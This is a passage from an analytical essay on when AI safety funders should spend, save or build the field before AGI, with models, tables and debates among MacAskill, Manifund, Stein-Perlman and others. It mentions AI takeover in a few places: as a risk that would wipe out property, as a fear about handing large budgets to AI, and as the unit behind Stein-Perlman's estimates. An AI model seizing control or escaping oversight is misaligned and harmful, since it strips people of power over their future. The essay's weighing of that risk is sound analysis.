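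Differences of this size barely affect the spending rate. For example, success could be given a weight of 1 if AGI comes within five years, 1.4 if it takes five to 15 years, and 0.8 if it takes longer, which roughly follows the average of the two sets of estimates. With the constant hazard, a seven-year median, a 5% return and η = 0.5, these weights raise the best initial rate from 14.8% to 15.6%. The extra weight on the middle dates favours waiting, but the lower weight on the late tail has a slightly larger effect in the opposite direction.

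Leverage changes the budget substantially only if it differs between dates by far more than 50%, as it does in Cook and Corlouer's wagers and in Cotton-Barratt's estimate of a tenfold difference in total work. A funder also has to avoid counting the same advantage twice. One reason Forethought gives for longer timelines offering more leverage is that money has more time to grow, but the spending models already include that in the investment return. Its other reasons include having more time to train researchers and build organisations, which the investment return doesn't capture.

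## When is it better to build the field than to do the work?

A funder that wants more research later can invest its money, or it can build the field by training researchers or starting organisations, which then bring in more people. Field-building can earn a far higher return than the stock market. But in these models, both approaches help only if they lead to research before AGI arrives, so a researcher who finishes training the month after adds nothing.

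Suppose a year of field-building work adds 0.2 researchers, a 20% return, and 3% of researchers leave the field each year. The table shows how many years of research those recruits do on average before AGI if the hazard is constant. For comparison, a year of direct research counts as 1 year.

| | Median 14 years | Median 7 years | Median 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits start at once | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
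| Recruits need two years of training | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

At a 40% return every figure doubles. Recruits who recruit others would raise the higher figures further.

If the date of AGI is known, returns don't diminish, recruits start at once and nobody leaves, the funder should only build the field until 1/g years before AGI, where g is the yearly return on field-building, and only do direct work after that. At a 20% return, a year of one person's recruiting brings in the equivalent of a fifth of a researcher, which takes five years to make up for the year of research given up. The funder should therefore switch five years before AGI, or two and a half years before it at a 40% return.

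*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that movement building can't always be better than direct work, because a movement that only ever recruits achieves nothing.

### Which work should come early?

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) described the main effects of timing before anyone had built a model of them. It lists one effect that favours working later and four that favour working sooner.

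| Effect | Why timing matters | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Distant threats are hard to see clearly, so early work may go to the wrong problem | Later work |
| Course setting | A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens | Earlier work |
| Self-improvement | Skills and better-run organisations pay off for longer | Earlier work |
| Growth | Money and people can bring in more money and people | Earlier work |
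| Serial depth | Some research has stages that can't run in parallel | Earlier work |

Nearsightedness mostly affects direct research. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then find that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Money, political influence and supporters are more flexible, because people can decide later how to use them. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of mostly course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more direct research in later decades. He was least sure about the effect of serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

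He thought it quite plausible that direct research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He made those guesses assuming a lot of time was left, based on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers.

Both advantages shrink when the deadline is closer. Ord suggested that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. At 20% growth a year, that return takes 25 years, and seven years of growth turns an hour into only 3.6. If a tenfold penalty for nearsightedness fades steadily over 25 years, waiting seven years makes research only about twice as valuable. The decade Ord set aside for building ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule, it is now time to shift towards direct work.

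Ord also made exceptions for early research that helps the field grow. Some of it shows whether a risk is real, and some earns the academic credibility that attracts other researchers. A commenter added that a movement needs to do interesting research to attract researchers, because only talking about it attracts people who like to talk. Ord warned that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

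### A movement with people and money

Sempere and Trammell (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, turned part of this into equations. Their movement has two stocks, money M and members L. It divides its money between direct work, recruiting and investment, and its members between direct work, recruiting and "earning to give", which means taking a paid job in order to donate. In one version it can also hire outsiders. Leaving out the details, the stocks change like this:

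M′ = rM + earnings − spending

L′ = F(aL, bM) − qL

Here a and b are the shares of members and money that go to recruiting, F is the number of recruits a year, and q is the share of members who leave each year.

In a sufficiently patient movement, membership levels off while the money keeps growing, because departures rise in proportion to membership but recruitment rises more slowly. For example, if a movement of L members gains 10√L members a year and loses 10% of them, it settles at 10,000 members, whatever size it starts at. The result assumes that extra money can't overcome the slowdown in recruitment. Sempere notes in a comment that if recruitment depends on the square root of members times money, the movement can keep growing forever by spending more.

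Spending on recruiting and spending on direct work both grow exponentially, but almost always at different rates. Eventually nearly all the money goes to whichever can more easily replace people with money. If that is recruiting, Sempere and Trammell call the outcome "Ponzi-esque". Earning to give probably dies out, because a rich movement has more use for its members' time than for their wages. This changed Trammell's mind. In 2020 he had argued that earning to give was still highly valuable because the ratio of money to people would simply fluctuate.

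The condition for patience matters a great deal for AI safety. In the notation used here, and with the AGI hazard counted as part of the discount rate, it is

h + d < r − (1 − η)γ

where γ is the yearly growth of labour productivity. With r = 5%, γ = 2%, η = 0.3 and no other discounting, the right-hand side is 3.6%, so the movement is patient only if the median time to AGI is more than about 19 years. With a seven-year median and ordinary investment returns, the long-run results don't apply. At a 20% return they would apply even with a four-year median.

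A commenter on Sempere and Trammell's post objected that the model accounts for members drifting away but not for donors leaving with their money. The reply was that losing this money would act like a lower investment return, which makes a real movement more likely to count as impatient. The model also leaves out a movement's ability to reduce existential risk, and research that makes later work more efficient. Both are central to AI safety funders' goals, so the model is more useful for showing why a field stops growing than for setting its budget.

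### Turning capacity into direct work

Cook and Corlouer's second model, built alongside their main one, has a deadline and tracks two stocks. The first, K, is capacity: people, skills, trust, money and some kinds of knowledge, all of which grow. The funder uses up capacity at a rate x to produce the second, C, which is direct work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. Examples are putting safety ideas into current AI systems or asking policymakers for favours.

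K′ = r(t)K − x

C′ = x^η · c(t) − λC

Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. The returns exponent is 0.3, as for research in the main model, and c(t) makes direct work gradually more expensive. With λ = 0.5, direct work loses about 39% of its value in a year. (The essay gives 37% as the share left after one year, but that is the share left after two.) The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of C. In the medium case, that chance is 25% if the funder spends half its capacity on direct work for a year and AGI then arrives.

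If the median date of AGI is 2030, the best plan uses 5–10% of capacity a year for direct work. If it is 2040 or 2050, the best plan starts at no more than around 3% a year. These figures can't be compared directly with the main model's 25–35% for a 2030 median, because the main model counts a grant that trains researchers as spending. Here such a grant can count as building capacity, so a funder could pay out a lot of money each year and still follow this plan.

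The second model's 2030 timeline also gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2040, compared with about 14% in the main model, and a higher chance of late arrival favours building. Cook and Corlouer prefer the main model for practical advice because funders know what they spend, whereas to use the second model they must classify every activity as either building capacity or using it up.

### Why does direct work peak so late?

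In every case, the heaviest use of capacity begins after the most likely date for AGI. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is still worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI falls. A commenter found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it was a reason to reject the model.

The result is surprising partly because the log-normal curve peaks long before its median. The dates below are calculated from the two points that define each timeline, counting from October 2022.

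| Median date | Most likely date | Chance that AGI comes later than the most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | early 2024 | 90% |
| 2040 | mid-2027 | 87% |
| 2050 | 2033 | 83% |

A funder who did most of its direct work before early 2024 would have been preparing for the first tenth of the distribution of AGI dates, so starting after the peak isn't absurd.

The commenter's doubt is still partly justified. Because direct work goes out of date quickly, it is useful mainly if AGI arrives soon after it. If success were linear, the best plan would increase direct work for roughly as long as capacity grows faster than p(t) falls, after allowing for the discount rate. On the 2030 timeline, p(t) falls by at most about 16% a year, the discount rate adds two percentage points, and capacity grows by at least 20% a year. Direct work would therefore keep rising forever, which is the same failure as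 in the simple model when waiting is always better.

The weak assumption is that capacity can always grow by 20% a year. A field of 1,100 people growing at that rate would have 10 million in 50 years. In a model that combined this deadline with Sempere and Trammell's limit on recruitment, direct work would probably start sooner.

### Labour in the Dickens model

After a reader asked how his 2021 model would treat people instead of money, Dickens reran it for labour, counting training and recruiting as ways to save labour for later. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour that safety would probably require, that capacity-building returned 20% a year, and that the median date of AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050 and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

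Much of this follows from starting with only 1% of the required labour. Growing at 20% a year, the field would need 25 years to reach 100%, so research before the late 2040s would probably fall short however the field divided its people.

That version treats researchers as used up once they have done some research. In a second version, they stay in the field, except for the 3% who leave each year. The plan was the same for the first three decades, but then about 30% of spending went to research from 2050 to 2080, and almost all of it went to capacity-building after that. The last phase probably comes from the value the model gives to resources left over after AGI. Dickens wasn't sure that he had modelled the problem correctly.

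Neither plan suits a funder with a much shorter timeline. A field that has 1% of the labour it needs and grows 20% a year will have only 3.6% after seven years. The funder then has to hope that the problem is much easier than it looks, and early research is worth more if it is.

### How fast has the field really grown?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count. It lists known organisations and estimates their staff, in full-time equivalents, from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. You can get a growth rate either by comparing the 2025 count with McAleese's 2022 count or by using the curves he fitted to the organisations' founding dates.

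| | 2022 count | 2025 count | Yearly growth between counts | Yearly growth from fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical staff | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | not given |

The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year on the fitted curve.

The two methods err in opposite directions. The 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier one missed, so comparing the counts overstates growth. The fitted curve assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, so it overstates the early field's size and understates its growth. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Another noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that he might be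 undercounting the present field by 50–100%.

These rates are close to the 20–40% in the models, but they don't directly measure the return on field-building. Some people would have joined without any recruiting, because AI became important. But the field might have grown faster if more of its members had been recruiting instead of doing research. A funder also needs to know how much the next field-builder would add, which could be much less than the average.

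In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, argues that many recent hires at safety organisations would do more good by starting or joining groups that build the field. The evidence includes surveys of and conversations with people now working on AI risk, which suggest that earlier programmes had large and predictable effects on them. This is good evidence that field-building has worked, but weaker evidence about programmes starting now, whose graduates may have only a few years to work before AGI. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* supports the grantmaker's view, arguing that new donations will leave effective altruism short of talent instead of money.

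### Do new organisations need time as well as money?

Most of the models leave out the time that organisations and funders need to develop, a problem that came up in the 2026 debate about saving for the intelligence explosion. Manifund argued that a new organisation needs calendar time to work out what to do, build trust among its staff and earn legitimacy outside. Money that arrives in 2030 can't fund an organisation with four years of experience unless somebody paid to start it in 2026. Funders need time too, because they learn from seeing which grants worked. Manifund doubts that going quickly from small gifts to huge ones works well, and gives MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of a donor who did it.

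Manifund thought that ordinary grants and field-building were much the same thing. MacAskill had divided philanthropy into what donors would have funded anyway, investment, and spending now that makes later giving faster and more effective. He said the last would often look best, so he and Manifund agree on the principle. But he put today's good opportunities at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Manifund thought donors could spend far more.

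The speed at which organisations can grow affects how much must go out early. As an illustration, suppose a funder wants to spend its whole budget between mid-2026 and mid-2033, and the amount the field can use well grows at a fixed rate. Ignoring investment returns, this is how much the funder would spend by the end of 2029, halfway through:

| Yearly growth in what the field can use | Share of budget spent by the end of 2029 |
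|---|---|
| 20% | 35% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 100% | 8% |

Manifund's recommended 30–50% fits a field that can grow only about as fast as technical AI safety has grown. MacAskill's 5% would require the field's capacity to more than double every year. Both have other reasons for their figures, but evidence about real organisations could narrow this disagreement.

The argument is strongest for projects with long lead times. A commenter on Manifund's post gave as examples growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) similarly argues that money spent on politics in 2026 can buy things it can't in 2028, because candidates and governments are forming their positions on AI now.

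The case for field-building is weaker as a reason to spend a large share of the budget at once, since starting an organisation is usually much cheaper than running it at full size. A funder could make many small grants now and keep most of its money for the organisations that succeed. It would then need enough time before AGI for those organisations to grow or, as MacAskill argues in Forethought's podcast, a way to spend most of the money usefully during the intelligence explosion.

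## Should funders save money to buy AI labour?

Nearly every schedule described so far assumes that money can't buy useful safety research once AGI has arrived. Will MacAskill challenged this assumption in the July 2026 Forethought podcast. AI systems that can do research can also do safety research, and a funder could buy computing time to run them. The best time to spend might then be during the intelligence explosion, and a funder who had already spent everything would miss it.

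### The case for waiting

MacAskill thinks a philanthropist who takes AGI seriously should expect to make perhaps 10 to 100 times their money, because the market doesn't seem to have priced AGI in. Over seven years, that would be a return of 39–93% a year.

MacAskill also expects money to become easier to use. Organisations grow slowly today because good people are hard to find and hire. If AI could fully replace human workers, a funder could hire as many AI researchers as it could pay for. Prices would also shift as thinking became cheap, and he expects some "crazy philanthropic bargains" for people who adapt faster than large institutions. The AI researchers could work on biodefence, information security, interpretability (working out how AI systems work internally) or neglected armchair subjects such as population ethics.

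A simple test for this argument is that saving a dollar beats spending it now if

q × G × k > 1

Here q is the chance that the money can still be used during the explosion, G is the factor by which it will have grown, and k is how much good a dollar does then compared with today. If money grows tenfold and has a 50% chance of being usable, saving matches spending now if a dollar spent during the explosion does a fifth as much good as a dollar today. If money grows at 5% a year for seven years, with the same chance of being usable, that dollar would need to do 1.4 times as much good.

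MacAskill's doubts are mostly about k. He worries most that learning to do large-scale philanthropy well may take a series of real-world trials, which AI labour cannot speed up. He also worries that new donors might take the best opportunities, that a richer world might offer fewer of them, and that very large sums might attract grifters. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because today's best projects can use all the money they have to give.

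MacAskill would have a large donor give away 5% of their money before the end of 2029, while Manifund would have them give away 30–50%. MacAskill's figure comes from a draft that Forethought hadn't published when Manifund replied in August. In October, MacAskill discussed the subject again in another podcast, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), which covers buying AI labour during the intelligence explosion and how donors might spend money after superintelligence.

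### How much would late money change the schedule?

The formula for a constant hazard can be extended to include AI labour. As an illustration, suppose that when AGI arrives the funder spends everything it has left, M, on AI labour, and gets b·M^η units of research for it. The best spending rate before AGI, s, then solves

(1 − η)s + h·b·s^(1−η) = h + d − ηr

With b = 0, this is the original formula. The size of b depends on how effectively the funder can spend a large sum on AI labour at once. In the original model, spending a whole fund in one year is wasteful because returns diminish within each year. If spending the fund on AI labour all at once achieved as much as spreading it evenly over n ordinary years, b would equal n^(1−η).

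The table uses a seven-year median, a 5% return, η = 0.3 and no discount rate. The last column counts from August 2026 and assumes that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029.

| AI labour absorbs the money as well as | Best spending rate at the start | Share of today's fund spent by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| (money is useless after AGI) | 12.0% a year | 36% |
| 1 ordinary year | 9.3% | 29% |
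| 10 ordinary years | 4.2% | 15% |
| 25 ordinary years | 2.3% | 8% |
| 50 ordinary years | 1.3% | 5% |

Manifund's range fits a funder who thinks late money is worth little or nothing, while MacAskill's 5% fits one who thinks AI labour can replace about half a century of ordinary grantmaking. Though it sounds extreme, the second view is consistent with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

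The table assumes that the money will certainly be usable. A 50% chance that it is unusable would halve b and raise the 5% in the last row to about 10%. Because returns still diminish at η = 0.3, a tenfold investment gain that arrived with AGI would only roughly double b, which would cancel out the halving. If AI labour removed diminishing returns, ten times the money would do ten times the good, so MacAskill's claims about investment and hiring strengthen the case for saving more when combined than they do separately.

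### Would it be too late to matter?

MacAskill had suggested that a foundation might hand its operations to an aligned AI. Manifund objected that a world where AI can do all this work is one where humans have already lost their influence. To Manifund, waiting until AI is even more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounded like letting AI take over. Manifund preferred to spend while people still have some power, and to increase the use of AI for good now, since AI can already do many tasks.

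This objection is strongest for alignment research. A funder can safely hand that work to AI systems only if the systems are already trustworthy or people can check their output. The objection applies less to biodefence or information security, where people can often judge or test whether a tool works.

The funder needs a period when AI is good enough to replace researchers but people haven't yet made the decisions that are hard to reverse, and the length of that period matters too. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses why an explosion driven only by better software would be faster and harder to govern than one that needed new chips and factories. If the period lasted a few months, a funder would need contracts, staff and research plans ready beforehand. MacAskill himself had written with Moorhouse that people can't always leave the challenges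 of an intelligence explosion to future AI, partly because some opportunities to act close early. That is a reason for even a funder who saves most of their money to keep funding work on those challenges now.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went further than Manifund. In a passage quoted under Manifund's reply, he called MacAskill's position "bonkers" and said that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. He argued that by the time the saved money is available, humanity will either have lost already or be winning, and if it is winning, funding will be plentiful and the best chances to influence events will have passed. He also objected that investing in AI, if it has any effect, speeds up the problem. He didn't object to hedging across different possible futures.

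Mowshowitz thinks that both q and k from the earlier test are small. His argument works well if survival is most of what matters, but MacAskill doesn't think it is. Manifund's author pointed out in a comment that MacAskill thinks the future could vary enormously in how good it is even if humanity survives, so "winning" would still leave most of the value undecided.

The numbers in the fifth section show how large this disagreement is. MacAskill valued a future without an AI takeover at only about 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the best possible future. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80%. Raising it to 81% adds 0.0005 to the expected value of the future. Raising the value of a future without a takeover from 0.05 to 0.06 instead adds 0.008, which is 16 times as much. For someone who values that future at 0.9, the two improvements are worth about the same.

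This doesn't settle when to spend, because MacAskill's argument also assumes that money will have more influence on the quality of the future during the explosion than it has now. Manifund gave the 2026 US elections as a counterexample. Campaigns and donors would spend about $20 billion on them, and it seemed extremely valuable to have wise leaders in government when the explosion comes.

### Stein-Perlman's estimates

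Zach Stein-Perlman, whose main project in mid-2026 was working out how philanthropists could buy AI labour, estimated the value of spending before, during and after the explosion. His unit is a "micro-AI-takeover-prevention-equivalent", which is as valuable as a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI takeover. At 1.5 units per $1 million, for example, $1 billion does as much good as lowering that chance by 0.15 percentage points. His figures are for the next dollar, valued in today's money.

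| When the money is spent | Units per $1 million | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the explosion, on AI safety nonprofits | about 1.5 | Spending at the 2026 level |
| During it, mostly on computing power | about 0.4, or perhaps 1 | Average investment growth for 0.4, better investing for 1 |
| After it, on a share of resources in space | about 0.5 | The fund's share of world wealth grows 150-fold |

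He called the estimate for the middle period very unstable and the one for the last period unstable. All three estimates still suggest that the next dollar should go to nonprofits now, and he thinks funders are spending too little. But if he controlled all AI safety philanthropy, he would still spend most of the money during the explosion. He estimates the total that will ever be available at more than $100 billion in today's terms, and thinks nonprofits can use only a small part of it.

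That conclusion rests on a short calculation. AI safety nonprofits receive about $1.5 billion a year, and Stein-Perlman assumes that this grows 1.6-fold each year while investments double. Every later year of funding therefore costs less in today's money, because the investments grow faster than the bill. Adding up all future years gives

$1.5 billion / ln(2/1.6) = $6.7 billion

He rounds this to $7 billion. This estimate doesn't account for superintelligence, which will end the spending at some point and would lower the total, or for the chance that nonprofits grow faster than 1.6-fold, which would raise it.

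He also called this sum unstable, because the nonprofits' spending grows 1.6-fold a year, which is close to the twofold growth of the investments. If spending grew 1.8-fold a year, the total would be $14 billion. If the investments earned an ordinary 5% instead of doubling, spending would grow much faster than they did, and seven years of funding would take about $64 billion of a $100 billion fund. (Yearly spending would have reached $40 billion by then, so its growth might well slow down first.) The claim that nonprofits need only a small part of the money therefore depends on investments doubling every year.

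His estimates also imply that funders should spend more than the $7 billion before the explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling spending on nonprofits halves the good that the last dollar does. Funders should then increase that spending until the last dollar is worth no more than it would be during the explosion. If late money is worth 1 unit per $1 million, they should spend 1.5 times as much as they do now, and if it is worth 0.4 units, 3.75 times as much. In today's money, that is $10–25 billion before superintelligence, or 10–25% of a $100 billion fund. This is between MacAskill's 5% and Manifund's 30–50%, although their figures only cover spending through the end of 2029.

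### Can AI investments really grow that fast?

When Dickens published his averaging rule in 2026, a reader told him that it should include investment returns, and that 50–100% a year would be a reasonable guess for a fund that bets on AI. The reader cited the record of a few such hedge funds and estimated that if AI, robotics and chips grow from about 3% of the world's capital today to nearly all of it after an intelligence explosion, an investor in the whole sector would make about 30 times their money over a decade. That is about 41% a year, so a fund would have to beat the sector to earn 50–100%.

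Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument. He expects AI companies to go from 4% of the world's wealth to 60%, a 15-fold gain, after allowing for new shares that dilute existing owners. He thinks a fund that chose investments well, borrowed to invest more and avoided tax could increase its own share 400-fold, before fees, by the time superintelligence arrives. He called this figure unstable too.

Dickens replied that an investor who extrapolates from the past should use the long-run market return of about 5% a year after inflation, while one who expects AI to do better needs a reason why other investors haven't noticed. A few excellent years aren't such a reason, because everyone else can see them too. If anything, he thought, they are weak evidence of poor returns to come. Stocks that have done very well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards, and mutual funds that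 beat the market have tended to drift back to average. He added that AI stocks might still be a good investment. A reader of Manifund's post similarly argued that if outsize returns were this easy, everyone who could earn them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

Dickens's reply works well against relying on the funds' past performance. The argument from AI's share of world wealth is harder to dismiss because it gives a reason to expect future gains. But it works only if investors underestimate the chance of an intelligence explosion. If they were certain of one and expected shareholders to keep the profits, AI companies would already be worth much more than 4% of the world's wealth.

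So the saver is betting on being better informed than the market, and specialists disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that one produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Suppose that AI investments grow 15-fold if this happens and lose half their value if it doesn't. The average result is 3.4 times the original money at a 20% chance and 7.75 times at 50%.

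A funder with diminishing returns should value the bet at less than its average payoff, because the 15th dollar buys less research than the first. At η = 0.3, the bet is worth a guaranteed return of 1.4 times the money at Erdil's probability of 20%, and 4.2 times at 50%. The higher probability therefore triples the value of investing in AI, though the two men agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different.

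Borrowing to invest makes this problem worse. Suppose an AI fund has an expected return of 40% a year and a yearly volatility of 60%. With η = 0.3, the funder should plan as if it earned a steady 27%. If it borrows at 5% to double its investment, the expected return rises to 75%, but the added risk lowers the equivalent steady return to 25%. A real fund might also lose everything, because an investor who has borrowed as much as they put in is wiped out if the investments fall by half, even if prices later recover. Stein-Perlman's 400-fold figure is an average over all outcomes, so a few enormous gains can make up for many total losses.

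Large funds are also limited in where they can invest. A hedge fund or a promising startup may not want billions of dollars more, and outsiders may not be able to buy into some of the most successful new companies until most of the growth is over. By Stein-Perlman's own rough numbers, about 7% of Anthropic will go to AI safety, and Anthropic is worth a little under 0.3% of the world's wealth. If that money alone grew 400-fold as a share of world wealth, it would make up about 8% of the total. One careful investor might achieve growth like that, but all AI safety funders together almost certainly couldn't.

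### What such returns would do to the models

At these rates of return, the simple model may have no best plan. One exists only if h + d is greater than ηr, as the second section showed. With η = 0.3 and no discount rate, a return of 50% a year meets this condition only if the median time to AGI is less than 5.7 years. At 100% a year, the median has to be less than 3.3 years. With a seven-year median, MacAskill's upper figure doesn't meet the condition. His lower figure, a tenfold gain over seven years, just meets it, and the best spending rate is then 0.05% a year.

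As before, this doesn't mean that funders should save everything, because such returns can't last. A sector that holds 4% of the world's wealth can't increase its share more than 25-fold. A funder that expects AI stocks to soar for a few years and then grow normally should put that into the model. It would still save a lot in the early years, but there would be a best time to start spending.

The timing of the gains also matters. AI shares might rise steadily over the years before AGI, or they might jump when investors see that an explosion has begun. A late jump would help a funder who plans to buy AI labour, as long as it can sell the shares fast enough, but would be of little benefit to one who can't use money after AGI.

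Funders who save money to buy AI labour may find it difficult to cash out in time. In an exchange published as *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a donor who invests in startups to give the profits away was asked about cashing out of Anthropic before the singularity. The donor called illiquidity a big constraint and agreed that the policy doesn't work well if timelines are very short. Anthropic has since listed its shares, which helps its investors, but money in private companies and closed funds is still illiquid.

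### Could money still buy anything?

To buy AI labour during the explosion, a funder needs someone to sell it computing power or access to the best AI systems. AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research, where an extra hour of AI work could be worth more than any customer would pay. Governments might also restrict access. The price of AI labour could also rise enough to cancel the fund's investment gains, as it would if the price and the fund both grew tenfold. Owning AI shares partly protects against this, since the companies that sell AI labour would profit from high prices. Stein-Perlman isn't sure that philanthropists will be able to turn money into computing power or use it well, and he says few people have worked on either problem.

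A funder could cheaply reduce some of this uncertainty now, for instance by trying to sign contracts for future computing power or by paying people to test which kinds of safety research AI systems can already do. This spending would make later spending more useful, so it can make sense even for a funder who plans to save nearly everything.

Money can matter after the explosion only if today's property rights survive it. If AI systems seize control, shares and bank accounts will probably be worth nothing. Even if AI systems obey people, the people in charge of them might have no reason to respect anyone else's property. Earlier technological changes have often replaced one elite with another. The counterargument is that AI systems trained to obey the law and serve their users would protect existing property by default, and that the people with the power to change the rules would mostly be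 rich owners themselves, with many more urgent things to deal with.

Stein-Perlman's estimate for the last period also depends on wealth buying control over resources in space, which he thinks is unlikely. He gets his figure of 0.5 units by multiplying a small chance by an enormous benefit, after a 150-fold increase in the fund's share of world wealth. A funder who is wary of such calculations can ignore this figure without changing much, since Stein-Perlman's estimate for nonprofits is three times as high.

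### Will the saver still want to give?

A donor who plans to give in ten years may never do so. Their values may change, other people may gain influence over the money, or they may keep waiting. Stein-Perlman lists waiting too long among the main dangers for anyone with a lot of money to give. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that in the last two periods when great fortunes were made, even wealthy Americans went on giving about 1–1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to get them to give more.

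The models include the risk that a donor abandons the plan in the discount rate. If that risk is 5% a year, the plan has a 70% chance of lasting seven years. The risk roughly cancels a 5% return, so a donor who invests in the general stock market gains almost nothing by waiting. It matters much less to a donor who really can expect ten times the money.

The two risks may also be connected. A donor whose fortune has grown 100-fold during a technological revolution has new friends, advisers and uses for the money, which may make them more likely to change their mind.

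MacAskill discussed ways for donors to bind their future selves, such as irrevocably giving their philanthropic money to independent foundations whose constitutions restrict its use. In Forethought's October podcast, he and Mia Taylor said that wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving. Handing over the money now without spending it yet protects against a donor's change of heart and keeps the investment gains. But the values of a foundation's staff and trustees can drift too. Tight rules would limit that drift, but the foundation also has to be free to buy things that nobody can describe yet, possibly within a few months.

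## How should one funder respond to the others?

In Cook and Corlouer's model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety. A real funder controls only part of it, and what its grants achieve depends on what everyone else is funding at the time. Trammell raised this problem in his comments on the model. Finding the best spending schedule is an optimisation problem, he wrote, if one funder sets the whole budget and nobody reacts to it. With several funders it becomes a problem in game theory, because each may change its plans in response to the others. Such games soon become too hard to solve as modellers add realistic details.

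### Why a patient funder lets others go first

Trammell solved a simple version of this game, in which the funders pay for the same public good and differ only in their patience. The patient funder from the second section, who spends nothing in the early years, comes from this version. In the simplest settings, the impatient funder spends nothing later on.

An impatient funder divides its money so that it values the last dollar spent this year as much as the last dollar spent next year. A patient funder gives next year more weight, so given the same total spending in each year, it prefers to wait. It keeps waiting until the impatient funder's money has run out.

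An AI safety funder that expects AGI later is in effect more patient, because the hazard rate adds to the discount rate and its hazard rate is lower. Suppose two funders have $50 million each and earn 5% a year, with η = 0.3 and no other discounting. Both assume a constant hazard rate, but one puts the median time to AGI at four years and the other at 14. They choose their plans at the start, and neither changes the other's view of timelines. The funder with the shorter timeline spends its whole fund in 7.6 years. The other spends nothing until then, and afterwards spends 4.9% of its capital a year, as it would if it were the only funder.

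| Long-timeline funder's share of the money | Years it waits | Chance, by its own estimate, that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.6 | 56% |
| 50% | 7.6 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 9% |

A small patient funder waits longest because other funders' money covers more of the early years. It also has the most to gain from waiting. Trammell finds that the benefit of spending according to its own low discount rate, rather than a higher one, typically grows without limit as its share of the starting money approaches zero.

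When the two funders have equal funds, the impatient one initially spends 28% of its capital a year, instead of the 23% it would choose alone, because it knows the other funder will pay for the later years. Trammell says impatient funders have a "first-mover advantage". He also found that in most versions of the game, both funders could do better by agreeing on a joint plan.

This result implies that a funder should spend when others don't. The patient funder waits only because the other funders' money will run out. If other funders are about to spend much more, the same reasoning favours spending now.

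### Does AI safety have one controller?

Cook replied to Trammell that the project began with funding to prevent AI from causing extreme suffering, where there was almost only one large funder. He conceded that work on existential risk fits that description less well. But he thought the simplification was good enough, because the funders of this work share a goal and he doubted that their work did much to change how AI companies behave.

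Funders with the same goal, investment returns and discount rate would together follow roughly the same spending schedule as a single funder. But a shared goal isn't quite enough, because Trammell calls the assumption of a common discount rate "knife-edge", meaning that even a small difference changes the outcome. AI safety funders disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each main funder gives. The totals and the last row are sums of its figures, in millions of dollars.

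| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

The totals count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. Control is also more concentrated than you would guess from the number of funders. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round.

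So Cook's simplification is still tolerable for 2026, but it probably won't be for much longer. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that people expect Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes. But Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", according to the Associated Press. The OpenAI Foundation has different priorities, including curing diseases. The other half of Cook's argument has also weakened. In his comments on the model, Trammell noted that it also requires AI developers to behave the same way whatever the funder does, which is harder to assume now that some of the largest new funders are the developers' founders, staff and affiliated foundations.

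### A rule for a small donor

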